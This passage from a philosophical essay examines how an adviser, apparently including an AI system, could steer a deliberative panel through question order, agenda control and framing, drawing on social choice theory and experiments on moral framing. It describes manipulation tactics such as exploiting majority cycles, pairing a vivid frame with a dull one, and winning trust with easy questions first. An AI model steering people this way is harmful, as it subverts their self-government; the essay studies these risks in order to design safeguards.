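Spinoza took his example of laws that even a king cannot repeal from chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, but the story is less encouraging than his use of it. Officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to forbid prayer to anyone but himself for thirty days. Daniel prays as usual, and the king spends the rest of the day trying to save him. The officials remind the king that the law cannot change, and he has Daniel thrown to the lions. Daniel survives only by a miracle. The officials could not have condemned him themselves,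 so they proposed a law whose consequences the king did not foresee and then held him to it.

An adviser could use a panel's bans in the same way. Members may notice that it steered an ordinary vote and vote again, but they could not reverse a steered vote on what to put beyond revision. A panel could also make a bad conclusion permanent without an adviser's influence. Aristotle thought carefully about ethics and defended slavery, and an assembly of his admirers might have barred later majorities from abolishing it.

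Such errors could last far longer than any constitution has. Lukas Finnveden claims that institutions based on artificial general intelligence could faithfully pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up and let it defend itself. He mostly claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Such an institution would give self-governing groups the means to bind themselves that Shepsle thinks they lack, but nobody could release them if the values turned out to be wrong.

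Binding conclusions early also means deciding with less help. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* favours short, renewable pauses in AI development partly because people could then decide on each extension with much better AI advice than they have now. A defender of early limits might answer that better advisers may also be better at steering. Thresholds and delays are a compromise between these worries, because a later group can still overcome them if enough of its members remain convinced for long enough. A ban protects better against a future adviser, but anyone who relies on it must assume that the people who wrote it, and whoever advised them, were right.

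## The view that no order or wording is neutral

Saying that an adviser steered a panel seems to imply that the panel would otherwise have reached a different, unsteered conclusion. Defenders of the fourth view doubt that there is one. Some question has to come first, and every question needs words, so members cannot consider the issues apart from how someone presents them. If steering means departing from a neutral presentation, every adviser steers, and so does every chair who writes an agenda.

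### The argument that choice architecture is unavoidable

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that governments and employers can improve people's decisions by arranging how options appear, without removing any. They called such an arrangement choice architecture. Sunstein later argued, in a passage quoted in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025), that choice architecture is inevitable. An employer with a pension plan can enrol everyone and let them leave, enrol nobody and let them join, or make each employee choose. Even the third policy is not neutral, because it forces people to spend time on a form they may not care about, and one answer still has to come first on that form. The panel's draft text raises the same difficulty. The draft can stand unless members reject it, or fall unless they adopt it. If members must instead choose between the draft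 and a rival, they will still read one of the two first.

Koralus accepts that people often need defaults because they have too many choices to consider. But he denies that framing effects are everywhere. Researchers have to work hard to find large and systematic ones, and for many choices a wide range of equivalent wordings gives roughly the same result. His reply shows that the argument confuses two claims. Every presentation has some order, but it doesn't follow that a different order would have led to a different conclusion. For instance, when there is a Condorcet winner, the order of sincere one-to-one votes doesn't change which option wins.

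Koralus also objects to calling every setting for a choice "architecture". Sunstein's usage covers a gust of wind or a full moon, if either affects what someone chooses. Koralus compares this to calling the uncharted Amazon a garden and concluding that garden design is inevitable. Many old cities took shape without a planner, and a panel's agenda can likewise grow out of the questions members happen to ask. That agenda may be a bad one, but its existence doesn't show that someone had to design it.

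### What fully informed people would conclude

One could try to compare the panel's conclusion with what its members would think if they knew everything relevant. Philosophers have taken a similar approach to what is good for a single person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses Peter Railton's version, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is "unworkable".

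Sobel and Connie Rosati base their objection on the fact that some things can be known only by experiencing them. To be fully informed, a person would have to know how an event feels from every point of view open to her, but she cannot occupy conflicting points of view at once. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's summary of the dispute, describes two ways around this. She could live the possible lives one after another and remember them all, but she would then bring knowledge to the later lives that someone simply living them would lack. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but she might then give conflicting verdicts, and nobody has said how to combine them.

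A panel has both problems on a small scale. Members who hear from a flooded-out farmer on Monday will respond to an economist on Tuesday differently than if she had spoken first. The organisers could split the panel into groups that meet the witnesses in different orders. The panel could then hold several points of view at once, which one person cannot do, but it would still need a rule for combining the groups' verdicts.

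Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the informed judge must never be wrong, and that no moral theory could meet that standard. A reader commenting on the summary instead suggests treating two lives as incomparable when a person's informed selves disagree about them, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. A panel that followed this suggestion would report that some of its questions have no settled answer, which would be honest but would not help a parliament that has to pass a budget.

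The purpose of the ideal conditions also matters. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in another comment on the summary, pointed out that we keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Similarly, if there are moral truths that do not depend on what the panel thinks, a good order makes the panel more likely to find them. "Distortion" then has a clear meaning, which is leading members away from those truths, but members who disagree about what is true cannot use this definition to check the adviser. If the panel's own reflection makes a conclusion right, it is unclear what could make one order of reflection better than another.

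This matters most for the Long Reflection. If people's views after a thousand years still depend on which arguments they heard first, several different consensuses could meet Ord's standard. Perhaps all reasonable orders lead to the same conclusion, but humanity can follow only one of them, so it couldn't check by comparing the results.

### Five possible baselines

Even without a neutral presentation, people may be able to agree on a baseline for measuring an adviser's influence. There are at least five candidates: the conclusion the panel reaches under every order, the average result over random orders, the result members would endorse after seeing the other orders, the result the panel still reaches after learning the adviser's methods, and the result without the adviser.

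The case of Dora, Emil and Faye is a hard case for the first of these tests. Suppose each of them stands for a bloc of twenty citizens, and the panel again decides P (future people count equally), the conditional and R (people today must make large sacrifices), with earlier decisions binding later ones. Two of the six orders lead to Dora's view, two to Emil's and two to Faye's, so no question gets the same answer under every order. The only conclusions that hold under every order are those the three blocs already share, such as that people owe no large sacrifices unless future people count equally. If a conclusion passes this test, the order did not produce it. But when no substantive conclusion passes, every order counts against the adviser, including one it drew by lot.

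The test is even harder to apply to wording, because three questions can be asked in only six orders but worded in an unlimited number of ways. Someone has to decide which wordings are fair enough to include.

Averaging over the orders gives the panel an answer to every question, but the answers contradict each other again. P passes under four of the six orders, and so does the conditional, while R passes under only two. If the panel takes the most common answer to each question, it accepts P, accepts that P requires sacrifices, and rejects the sacrifices. It could instead draw one order by lot and keep the result, which gives each bloc an equal chance but doesn't show what the panel as a whole thinks. The average also depends on which agendas go into the draw. The small budget in the earlier example always won one-to-one votes but could lose when the panel voted between sets of options,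 so its average success depends on how many agendas of each kind the organisers include.

An experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron shows how these two baselines can differ. Participants read about Nick, who lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Some first read a version in which the two are strangers, then one in which they are acquaintances, then one in which they are friends. The others read the versions in reverse order. In the first group, 88 per cent rated the lie as worse when Kathy was a friend than when she was a stranger, compared with 66 per cent in the second.

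Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, uses these figures to estimate how often a frame, such as wording or order, determines a belief. On her definition, a frame determines a belief when the person would have formed an inconsistent belief if only the frame had changed. She takes the difference between the groups as the share of judgments that depended on the order, which gives 22 per cent, with 78 per cent unaffected. This assumes that the order pushed everyone the same way. If it pushed some people the other way, their changes would partly cancel out in the totals, and the true share of judgments that depended on the order would be higher.

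Suppose the sixty citizens divide in the same way over whether it is worse to deceive a friend. About 53 would say yes after one order and 40 after the other. At least 13 members would change their answers with the order, and as many as 27 might, but a simple majority would say yes both times. The order can therefore change many members' judgments without changing the panel's conclusion.

Now suppose the panel needs 46 votes, the threshold considered earlier for irreversible decisions. The claim passes after one order and fails after the other, but the average vote is 46.5, just enough to pass. If the baseline is what the panel concludes under every order, an adviser that chose the favourable order has produced a conclusion the panel did not firmly hold, whereas if the baseline is the average vote, it has only helped the panel reach the conclusion it holds on average.

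Endorsement seems better suited to deliberation than either of these, because it lets members respond to what they learn. The adviser could show all three blocs the three results and ask which they accept. Some members might notice a conflict in their own views and change their minds. If nobody does, the vote is 20 to 20 to 20. Any two blocs disagree on exactly two questions, so there is no obvious compromise. The order in which members see the results might also affect which one they endorse.

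People may also endorse a process because of what it did to them. Shemmer imagines someone whose fully informed self has converted to a religion, which the information allowed but did not require. The convert would like his former self to follow, but his former self has no good reason to. Shemmer therefore requires that the advice be justifiable, at least in principle, to the person receiving it or to someone that person reasonably trusts. The panel could apply this test to its agenda. Emil and Faye may lose if the panel takes P first, but an adviser can justify that order to them by explaining that the question of sacrifices makes little sense until members have considered whom the sacrifices are for. Telling them that R passes this way would not justify the order.

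Trust in the adviser may depend on order. In an experiment on financial advice, *First Impressions Matter* found that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad. An adviser could also manipulate people's opinions of it through the order and difficulty of the topics. An adviser to the panel might start with easy questions, on which members can see that it is right, and they might then be more willing to endorse how it handles the hard ones.

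An adviser's influence can survive disclosure and still do harm, although disclosure is an appealing baseline because an influence that works only in secret looks like a trick. Under one procedure, Anna, Ben and Carla adopted draft w even though all three preferred the default and the adviser had announced its whole agenda. Disclosing the agenda could not help them because they already understood what it would do. The adviser therefore passes the test on this baseline, yet all three would have been better off if there had been no adviser and the panel had kept its default.

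Disclosure is also harder when an adviser deals with each member separately. Sunstein holds that officials owe citizens transparency, and he has suggested that AI could tailor nudges to individuals. Koralus thinks these ideas conflict. If one person sees a warning label and another does not, they have no shared experience to base a complaint on, and a general notice that the AI "may contain nudges" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. A panel whose members each get a different explanation of the same evidence would have a similar problem, even if every member knew the explanations differed.

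The result without the adviser is the most natural baseline for measuring the adviser's effect, but it has less claim to be neutral. If the evidence pack happens to cover P, then the conditional, then R, a panel left to itself may follow that order and adopt Dora's view. An adviser that starts with R and ends with P leads the panel to Faye's view instead. The adviser has changed the result, but forty of the sixty citizens disagreed with the original result too. Under this baseline, help from the adviser also counts as influence, even when the adviser only corrects members who have misread the evidence.

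Koralus offers a better reason to give some weight to what people do without a designer. He argues that science and markets correct themselves because many people adapt separately to what they find, and that a central system that filters everyone's choices through one model can weaken this ability. Similarly, panel members who set their own agenda can notice partway through that they started with the wrong item. But Koralus adds that decentralised systems are not always open to new ideas or directed at the truth. A panel without an adviser may just follow its loudest member.

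### Whether intent matters

The five baselines disagree because they measure different things, such as how robust a conclusion is or how much an adviser changed it. Steering can be defined without any of them, because an adviser can aim at a chosen result whether or not some other order would have been neutral. Sunstein himself accepts that some nudges are wrong because of their ends, such as when officials use them to entrench the current government. The panel must start somewhere, but that doesn't excuse an adviser that chooses the starting point so that R will pass, just as having to deal cards in some order doesn't excuse a dealer who stacks the deck.

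Intent matters less obviously when the effect is the same. Suppose two panels vote on P, the conditional and R in that order, one because its adviser drew the order by lot and the other because its adviser wanted R. Both adopt R. The members of both panels have heard the same arguments, and R has the same support in each. Someone deciding whether to believe R learns nothing from the adviser's motive beyond what the list of votes already shows. On Demaree-Cotton's account, too, a judgment that depends on a frame is unreliable whoever chose the frame.

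The difference between drawing orders by lot and letting an adviser choose them becomes clear over many decisions. Suppose a panel faces ten sets of linked questions. In each set, the order determines which of three results the panel reaches, a random order makes each result equally likely, and one result suits the adviser. If the panel draws every order by lot, the chance that all ten results suit the adviser is 1 in 59,049. If the adviser chooses the orders and knows the members' views, it can get all ten. An adviser with an aim can also respond to safeguards. If the organisers fix the order, it can use the wording instead, which a lottery cannot do.

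Intent is hard to establish in a person and may be harder still in an AI system, but one can ask instead whether the adviser's choice depended on the result. If the members' views had been different, so that starting with P would have defeated R, would the adviser have started somewhere else? If so, the result was guiding its choice. The result was not guiding its choice if it would have started with P anyway because the other questions build on P. This test also applies to a system with no intentions in the ordinary sense, such as one whose training happened to reward orders that led to a certain kind of conclusion.

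It also covers an adviser that does nothing. Suppose an adviser wants R, and the evidence pack already puts the questions in the order that leads to R. The adviser leaves that order alone but would have changed any other. Sunstein thinks the distinction between acts and omissions may be incoherent, and on that view this adviser is as responsible as one that wrote the order itself. Koralus replies that a government has to keep the distinction, because a liberal government must leave alone many things it has no right to stop. The reply has some force for advisers too, because an adviser that had to correct every order it expected to lead to a worse conclusion would need to decide which conclusions were worse, and would end up steering constantly. But the adviser that wants R is not showing that sort of restraint, since it leaves an order alone only when it likes the result.

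## Whether order and framing effects survive expertise and reflection

An adviser can exploit a majority cycle without changing anyone's mind, but one that relies on wording, or on the order in which members hear examples, has to change what members judge to be right. If trained or reflective people resist these effects, the organisers could protect the panel by choosing members with training in ethics or by giving ordinary members time to think. Moral philosophers are a good group to test because they already know the standard cases and arguments.

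### The order of cases

Much of the research uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which kills him. Most people object to pushing the man, but many see nothing wrong with flipping the switch.

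In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave cases like these to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics, and varied which case in each pair came first. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table shows the percentage who gave Switch and Push the same rating.

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
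|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53 | 68 |
| Academics in other fields | 55 | 71 |
| Philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and expertise in ethics | 50 | 75 |

Order affected philosophers at least as much as anyone else, and the 91 ethicists in the last row were no less affected than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, describes how this effect arises. People who start with Push condemn it and then tend to condemn Switch too, while people who start with Switch accept it but still condemn Push. Order therefore changes the verdict on Switch more than the verdict on Push.

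Two other kinds of case gave similar results. One compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and the other compared snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer him one. Order could reasonably affect people's answers if the first case in a pair taught them something relevant to the second. That is plausible for people new to the subject, but an ethics professor is unlikely to learn much from reading about Push again.

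The last part of the experiment matters more for a panel because it concerned a general principle, the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect of pursuing it. It is usually used to explain why pushing the man might be wrong and flipping the switch permissible. After rating all the cases, 62 per cent of the philosophers who had seen Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen Push first. At those rates, a panel of sixty such philosophers would endorse the doctrine by 37 votes to 23 if they saw Switch first and reject it by 32 to 28 if they saw Push first.

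The gap widened when Schwitzgebel and Cushman also reversed the pair about luck. When both pairs were in the order that encourages people to treat the cases differently, 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when both were in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a doctorate and expertise in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. Case order did not affect how non-philosophers answered this question, perhaps because few of them saw that the principle was relevant to the boxcar case.

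Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophical skill, in cases like these, is mostly skill at finding principles to justify verdicts reached for other reasons. One reader of his post objected that working from verdicts to principles is a respectable method in ethics. He replied that his concern is what drives the verdicts, since few philosophers would accept the order of two paragraphs as a reason. If he is right, expertise might even help an adviser steer a panel. When members see the connection between a case and a principle, the order that affects their verdict on the case will also affect whether they accept the principle, and a panel whose earlier decisions bind later ones would then be stuck with that principle.

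### Making people stop and think

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether philosophers could avoid order and framing effects by reconsidering their answers. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides of each case, and about how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of it. These participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long as the others on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

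Each participant saw Switch and either Push or a third case, Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops someone through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Across all participants, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when Switch came second. For Drop and Switch, 46 per cent rated the two the same when Switch came first, and 70 per cent did when it came second.

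Participants also chose between a sure option and a gamble in two versions of the disease problem, one about a nuclear accident. When the first version they saw described how many people would die, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble. When it described how many would be saved, 32 per cent did. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. The philosophers were slightly more cautious overall, but the wording affected their choices just as much.

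The extra reflection affected people's answers but did not make them less dependent on order or wording. In the reflection group, 39 per cent rated the two boxcar cases the same, compared with 54 per cent of the other participants, and the gap between the two orders remained. About three quarters of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine, and a fifth claimed expertise on them, but neither group showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the cases the same rose from 26 per cent with Switch first to 56 per cent with Switch second, while among the other philosophers it rose only from 42 to 52 per cent. The difference between those rises could be due to chance, since there were only about a hundred specialists.

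These results do not rule out a small benefit from expertise. Philosophers as a whole showed slightly smaller order effects on the trolley cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. A minute and a half of thought is also different from a few days of deliberation, which give a panel member time to sleep on a question, read about it and come back to it.

The wordings in the disease problem may also differ in content. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, people could reasonably prefer the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second, and the effect would not count as framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because people who had just seen the opposite wording split more evenly between the options, although they presumably read the sentence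 the same way. They also expected experts on framing to know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

### Verdicts and principles

The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the effect of case order on philosophers' principles. Fifty-nine per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw it second. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be up to 6 points in the direction of the 2012 result or up to 12 points in the opposite direction.

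Unlike the earlier experiment, the later one left out the cases about luck, added the disease problem and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original ones and had not heard of the earlier research. That is too few to show whether the first result was a fluke.

In the 2015 figures, the order of the cases moved verdicts on the boxcar by more than 20 points but hardly moved philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect. Taken alone, this suggests that people's views about which features of an action matter are steadier than their verdicts on cases. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found signs that principles can shift. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen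 Push. Among non-philosophers, 60 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Push and 50 per cent after seeing Drop, although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. An adviser choosing which example to put in a briefing might therefore affect a panel's vote on a principle, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about verdicts.

### Whether the experiments tested expertise

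In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini thinks the 2012 results are odd enough to call for caution. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years doesn't need to form a new intuition about it. She can report her usual answer, and the order of the cases shouldn't affect her memory of it. If some philosophers changed their answers anyway, perhaps they had no settled view. The experiment would then have measured passing reactions rather than what John Rawls called considered judgments, the confident, stable judgments that philosophers try to use when they build theories.

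*Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"* replies that Rini gives no evidence for the empirical premises she relies on. The 2015 experiment also bears on her objection, because 40 per cent of the philosophers in it said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine before taking part, and order affected them no less than it affected the rest. A survey question may not pick out people with considered judgments, but if philosophers can't tell which of their opinions are stable, the organisers of a panel could hardly select members for having stable opinions.

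*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) looked beyond trolley cases and order effects, testing five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, Carl sees a shark swimming towards five people and can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim with an ending that described the fisherman being killed.

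Across the five scenarios, wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the stricter of two tests, only the disease problem clearly affected philosophers, while both it and the shark scenario affected laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for philosophers in some cases, though one that nobody could have predicted without an experiment. The evidence for this advantage is thin, since the shark result would lose its significance after a correction for testing several effects, as Wiegmann acknowledged in reply to a question from Schwitzgebel.

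Horvath and Wiegmann think one of the five effects is probably not real. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported that philosophers judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of this kind in either group. Single experiments in this field can mislead, so it helps to look at many together.

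### The average effect of positive and negative wording

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. When each person saw only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which researchers usually call moderate.

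The effect averaged 0.55 in the disease problem and 0.46 in other scenarios. It was about as large for non-students as for students, and about as large whether or not the question involved anyone's life. But it varied a great deal between experiments. One estimate implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If these effects follow a bell curve, some wordings have almost no effect and others have at least twice the average.

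Published experiments probably exaggerate the effect. There were fewer small experiments with weak results than expected, and many results were right at the usual cutoff for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimated results for the missing experiments, the average effect fell to 0.22, which is small but clearly above zero. The true average could be higher or lower, because nobody knows what the missing experiments found.

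### How many judgments a frame decides

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, had argued earlier that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so people need arguments to back them up. Demaree-Cotton accepts his standard of justification but not his conclusion. She argues that moral intuition, like eyesight, need not be perfectly reliable, and that the important question is how likely it is that a frame decided a given judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45 per cent chance of error would be too high, but she argues that he never showed that framing raises the chance to near that level.

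In the experiment about selling a defective car, the order changed at least 22 per cent of judgments. A person whose answer depends on the order is right under one order and wrong under the other, so if both are equally common, the order guarantees an error rate of only 11 per cent. McDonald and colleagues report her overall result as about 80 per cent of intuitions staying the same when the frame changes. They object that a difference between two groups does not show how likely any one person is to be swayed, because a few people may be very easy to sway and others immune. Only experiments that show each person both frames can settle that, and McDonald and colleagues found just 19 articles with such experiments.

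An average can also hide how fragile the more popular answer is, as Demaree-Cotton notes. Among the philosophers who faced the disease problem in 2015, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the wording described deaths and 32 per cent when it described lives saved, so at least 47 per cent of choices depended on the wording. Most of those who gave the more popular answer would have switched under the other wording. This applies to at least 47 out of 79, or 59 per cent, of those who chose the gamble after reading about deaths, and at least 47 out of 68, or 69 per cent, of those who chose the sure option after reading about lives saved.

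### What a small effect does to a vote

Most moral judgments may well survive a change of wording, but an adviser needs to change only enough votes to shift the majority. The number of votes an average effect can change depends on how divided the members already are.

Suppose an adviser can choose between two wordings of a yes-or-no question, and each member sees only one. Members' leanings towards yes follow a bell curve, and those above a certain point vote yes. The more favourable wording raises everyone's leaning by the same amount, either 0.22 or 0.50 standard deviations. The first column below gives support halfway between the two wordings, a reference point that need not be neutral. The other columns give the percentage voting yes under the less and the more favourable wording.

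| Halfway support | With an effect of 0.22 | With an effect of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 or 54 | 40 or 60 |
| 55 | 51 or 59 | 45 or 65 |
| 65 | 61 or 69 | 55 or 74 |
| 80 | 77 or 83 | 72 or 86 |

The adviser can use the smaller effect to reverse a majority when halfway support lies between 45.6 and 54.4 per cent, and the larger effect when it lies between 40.1 and 59.9 per cent. Either effect is therefore enough when opinion is evenly split, but only the larger is enough at 55 per cent, and neither is at 65 per cent.

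If a vote counts as close when halfway support is between 40 and 60 per cent, and close votes are spread evenly over that range, the smaller effect could reverse votes across 8.8 of the 20 percentage points, or 44 per cent of close votes. The larger effect could reverse nearly all of them. If votes were spread evenly from no support to full support, the two effects could reverse 9 and 20 per cent of all votes. An adviser who chose the wording would gain only half of these shares compared with drawing it by lot, because the draw would produce the adviser's preferred result in half of the reversible votes.

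The calculation leaves out discussion and assumes that a wording moves everyone equally. It also assumes that the adviser uses a pair of wordings with an average effect. Effects vary so much that an adviser that could test many wordings beforehand might find a pair with a much larger effect. However, the organisers could check the wording of any close vote, which would be easier than checking every vote.

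Irreversible decisions need 46 votes, or 77 per cent, so a proposal with 80 per cent support would pass only narrowly, and the larger effect would be enough to defeat it.

Sequencing can overrule a majority even when the vote is not close. In the panel of three blocs, the majorities on P, the conditional and R were all 40 to 20. If those figures represent halfway support, neither average effect would overturn any of these majorities, but every order of the questions overruled one of them.

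## Whether order and framing effects survive group discussion and opposing frames

The philosophers who judged the trolley cases answered alone. A member of a panel of sixty can discuss the question with the others, and one of them may describe it in a way she would not have thought of.

Discussion does not always reduce bias, though. In *Bias in Judgment*, Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer (1996) reviewed research on whether groups are more biased than individuals and found no general pattern. Their theoretical analysis suggested that the answer depends above all on how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision.

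The larger framing effect in the earlier calculation illustrates this. When opinion was evenly divided, 40 per cent voted yes under one wording and 60 per cent under the other. Suppose people form groups of nine in which everyone has read the same wording, and each group adopts the view most of its members held at the start. About 27 per cent of groups will then say yes under the first wording and 73 per cent under the second, so discussion widens the gap from 20 points to 47.

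Suppose instead that one person in five would notice that the two wordings describe the same plan, and could convince the others to ignore the difference. About 87 per cent of groups would contain at least one such person, so discussion would remove most of the effect. Which of the two models is closer to the truth depends partly on what the group's members have read.

### Talking to people who saw something else

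James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested whether framing effects survive group discussion, using two versions of an article about campaign finance reform in the United States. One stressed free speech and the other the influence of special interests. Some participants then gave their opinions without discussing the subject. Others discussed it first, either with people who had read the same version or in groups that included readers of both.

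Talking to people who had read the same article did not reduce the framing effect, but conversations between readers of different articles eliminated it. The effect also faded quickly even without such conversations. This offers some protection if the panel votes weeks after reading a summary, but less if the adviser writes a new summary every night and can call a vote the next morning.

These two articles differed in content as well as wording. A reader who learns that a reform might restrict speech has a reason to oppose it, so some of what Druckman and Nelson measured was probably ordinary persuasion. *Political Preference Formation* (Druckman 2004) used problems whose descriptions were meant to be equivalent, including the disease problem. Compared with seeing only one wording, also seeing the opposite wording greatly reduced the framing effects and often eliminated them. Talking in groups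 whose members had read different wordings did the same. Discussion in groups whose members had all read the same wording reduced the effects less reliably.

Panel organisers could easily create mixed groups by giving half the members one wording and half the other, instead of giving everyone the same summary. If a panel of sixty is split this way and then divided by lot into groups of six, each group has only about a 2.4 per cent chance of containing readers of just one wording.

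Members may still bring opposing descriptions of their own. A farmer and a conservationist will probably describe a wetland differently, whatever the summary calls it. But members are less likely to supply a missing description when the question is unfamiliar, such as what we owe to people living ten thousand years from now.

### When one side has the better slogan

Outside the laboratory, people often hear both sides describe an issue. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued that researchers had exaggerated the power of framing by showing people one side at a time. In one experiment, they asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Support was higher when the question mentioned free speech than when it mentioned the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations tended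 to side with the one that matched their own values.

Defenders of better rules would hope for this result. If it held generally, a panel could require every summary to describe each question from both sides, and members would then rely on what they already believed.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, found that competition between frames changed framing effects but did not eliminate them. They studied opinions about an extremist rally and a plan to manage urban growth, varying the strength of the competing frames and the number of frames people heard. A strong frame here is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is true or relevant. Two opposing strong frames tended to cancel out. When a strong frame met a weak one, the strong frame usually prevailed, even if people encountered the weak one more often.

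A rule that gives both sides equal space therefore leaves the adviser considerable room to steer the panel. The adviser could set a vivid case for protecting the wetland beside a dull but accurate case for draining it, and nobody could complain that it had left one side out. The panel would do better to let supporters of each view write or approve the case for it.

The problem is smaller when two wordings are equivalent. The adviser can say that a plan keeps 90 per cent of the wetland and destroys 10 per cent, and those two figures cover the whole wetland. But an issue such as duties to future people has many sides, so someone must choose which two to set against each other.

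### Thirteen issues in nine deliberative polls

None of these experiments lasted as long as a panel does. Deliberative polls come closer, because a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials and then spends a weekend in small groups and in sessions with experts. Moderators are trained to steer the discussion as little as possible. Participants answer the same questions before and after.

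List and colleagues used nine of these polls, covering thirteen issues, to test whether discussion brings preferences closer to single-peakedness, which would make majority cycles less likely. Six polls took place in Texas and asked about electricity. The others asked about the British monarchy, whether Australia should become a republic, and, in New Haven, Connecticut, the future of the airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns.

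For each issue, List and colleagues looked for the order of options that made the most people's rankings single-peaked, and recorded the share of people whose rankings fitted it. That share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points, or about six members of a panel of sixty. The change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share fitting before | Average change, in points |
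|---|---|---|---|
| Low | six on electricity policies, one on revenue sharing | 48.6 per cent | +14.1 |
| Moderate | three on the goals of electricity policy | 30.8 per cent | +11.6 |
| High | the British monarchy, the Australian republic, the airport | 75.1 per cent | −0.6 |

With three options and no ties, at least two thirds of any group will fit some shared order of the options. With four, the minimum is one third. The high-attention issues had three options each and the low-attention ones had four, so both began only about a quarter of the way from their minimum to a perfect fit. The high figure in the last row therefore doesn't show that people had already agreed on how to think about the monarchy. The two kinds of issue still differ in how much they changed after an adjustment for these minimums.

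List and colleagues calculated that the rise would be statistically significant on nine of the thirteen issues if the changes followed a normal distribution. They treat this as a rough guide because the best-fitting order can change between the two surveys.

Agreement on the best option rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average, so people did not simply come to want the same thing. Participants who knew more at the end also moved further toward a common order than those who knew less. Over the ten issues with enough factual questions for a comparison, the share fitting a common order rose by an average of 14.7 points in the better-informed half and 5.2 in the other. On the three high-attention issues, it rose by 8.1 points among the better informed and fell by 10.6 among the rest.

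List and colleagues argue that this makes it less likely that participants were merely copying the rankings of politicians they trusted. It does not show where the common order came from, because someone can learn a great deal from a briefing and also adopt its framing of the issue. If a briefing on electricity compares every option by cost and pollution, the people who read it most carefully may be the most likely to arrange the options by cost and pollution too.

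The best-fitting order changed on eight of the thirteen issues. The Condorcet winner also changed on eight, though not quite the same eight. Discussion can therefore change both the terms of a disagreement and its result. The polls had neutral moderators and balanced briefings, so we cannot tell from them what would have happened if someone had tried to choose the terms.

Majority votes can also form a cycle when nearly everyone's ranking fits a common order. Suppose 29 citizens share Ruth's ranking of the first duty to future generations (survival, nature, wealth), 29 share Ines's (wealth, survival, nature) and two share Omar's (nature, wealth, survival). The first 58 rankings fit a scale with survival in the middle. Yet survival beats nature by 58 to 2, nature beats wealth by 31 to 29, and wealth beats survival by 31 to 29. If citizens vote sincerely, an adviser that controls the order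 of the votes could still get any of the three conclusions.

Such a cycle requires two very close votes, so it should be uncommon. List and colleagues generated a million random sets of rankings over three options and found that a Condorcet winner became more likely as more people's rankings fitted one order. Discussion makes an adviser less likely to find a cycle to exploit, at least on unfamiliar issues. But an adviser that knows how the members would vote can check whether a cycle exists.

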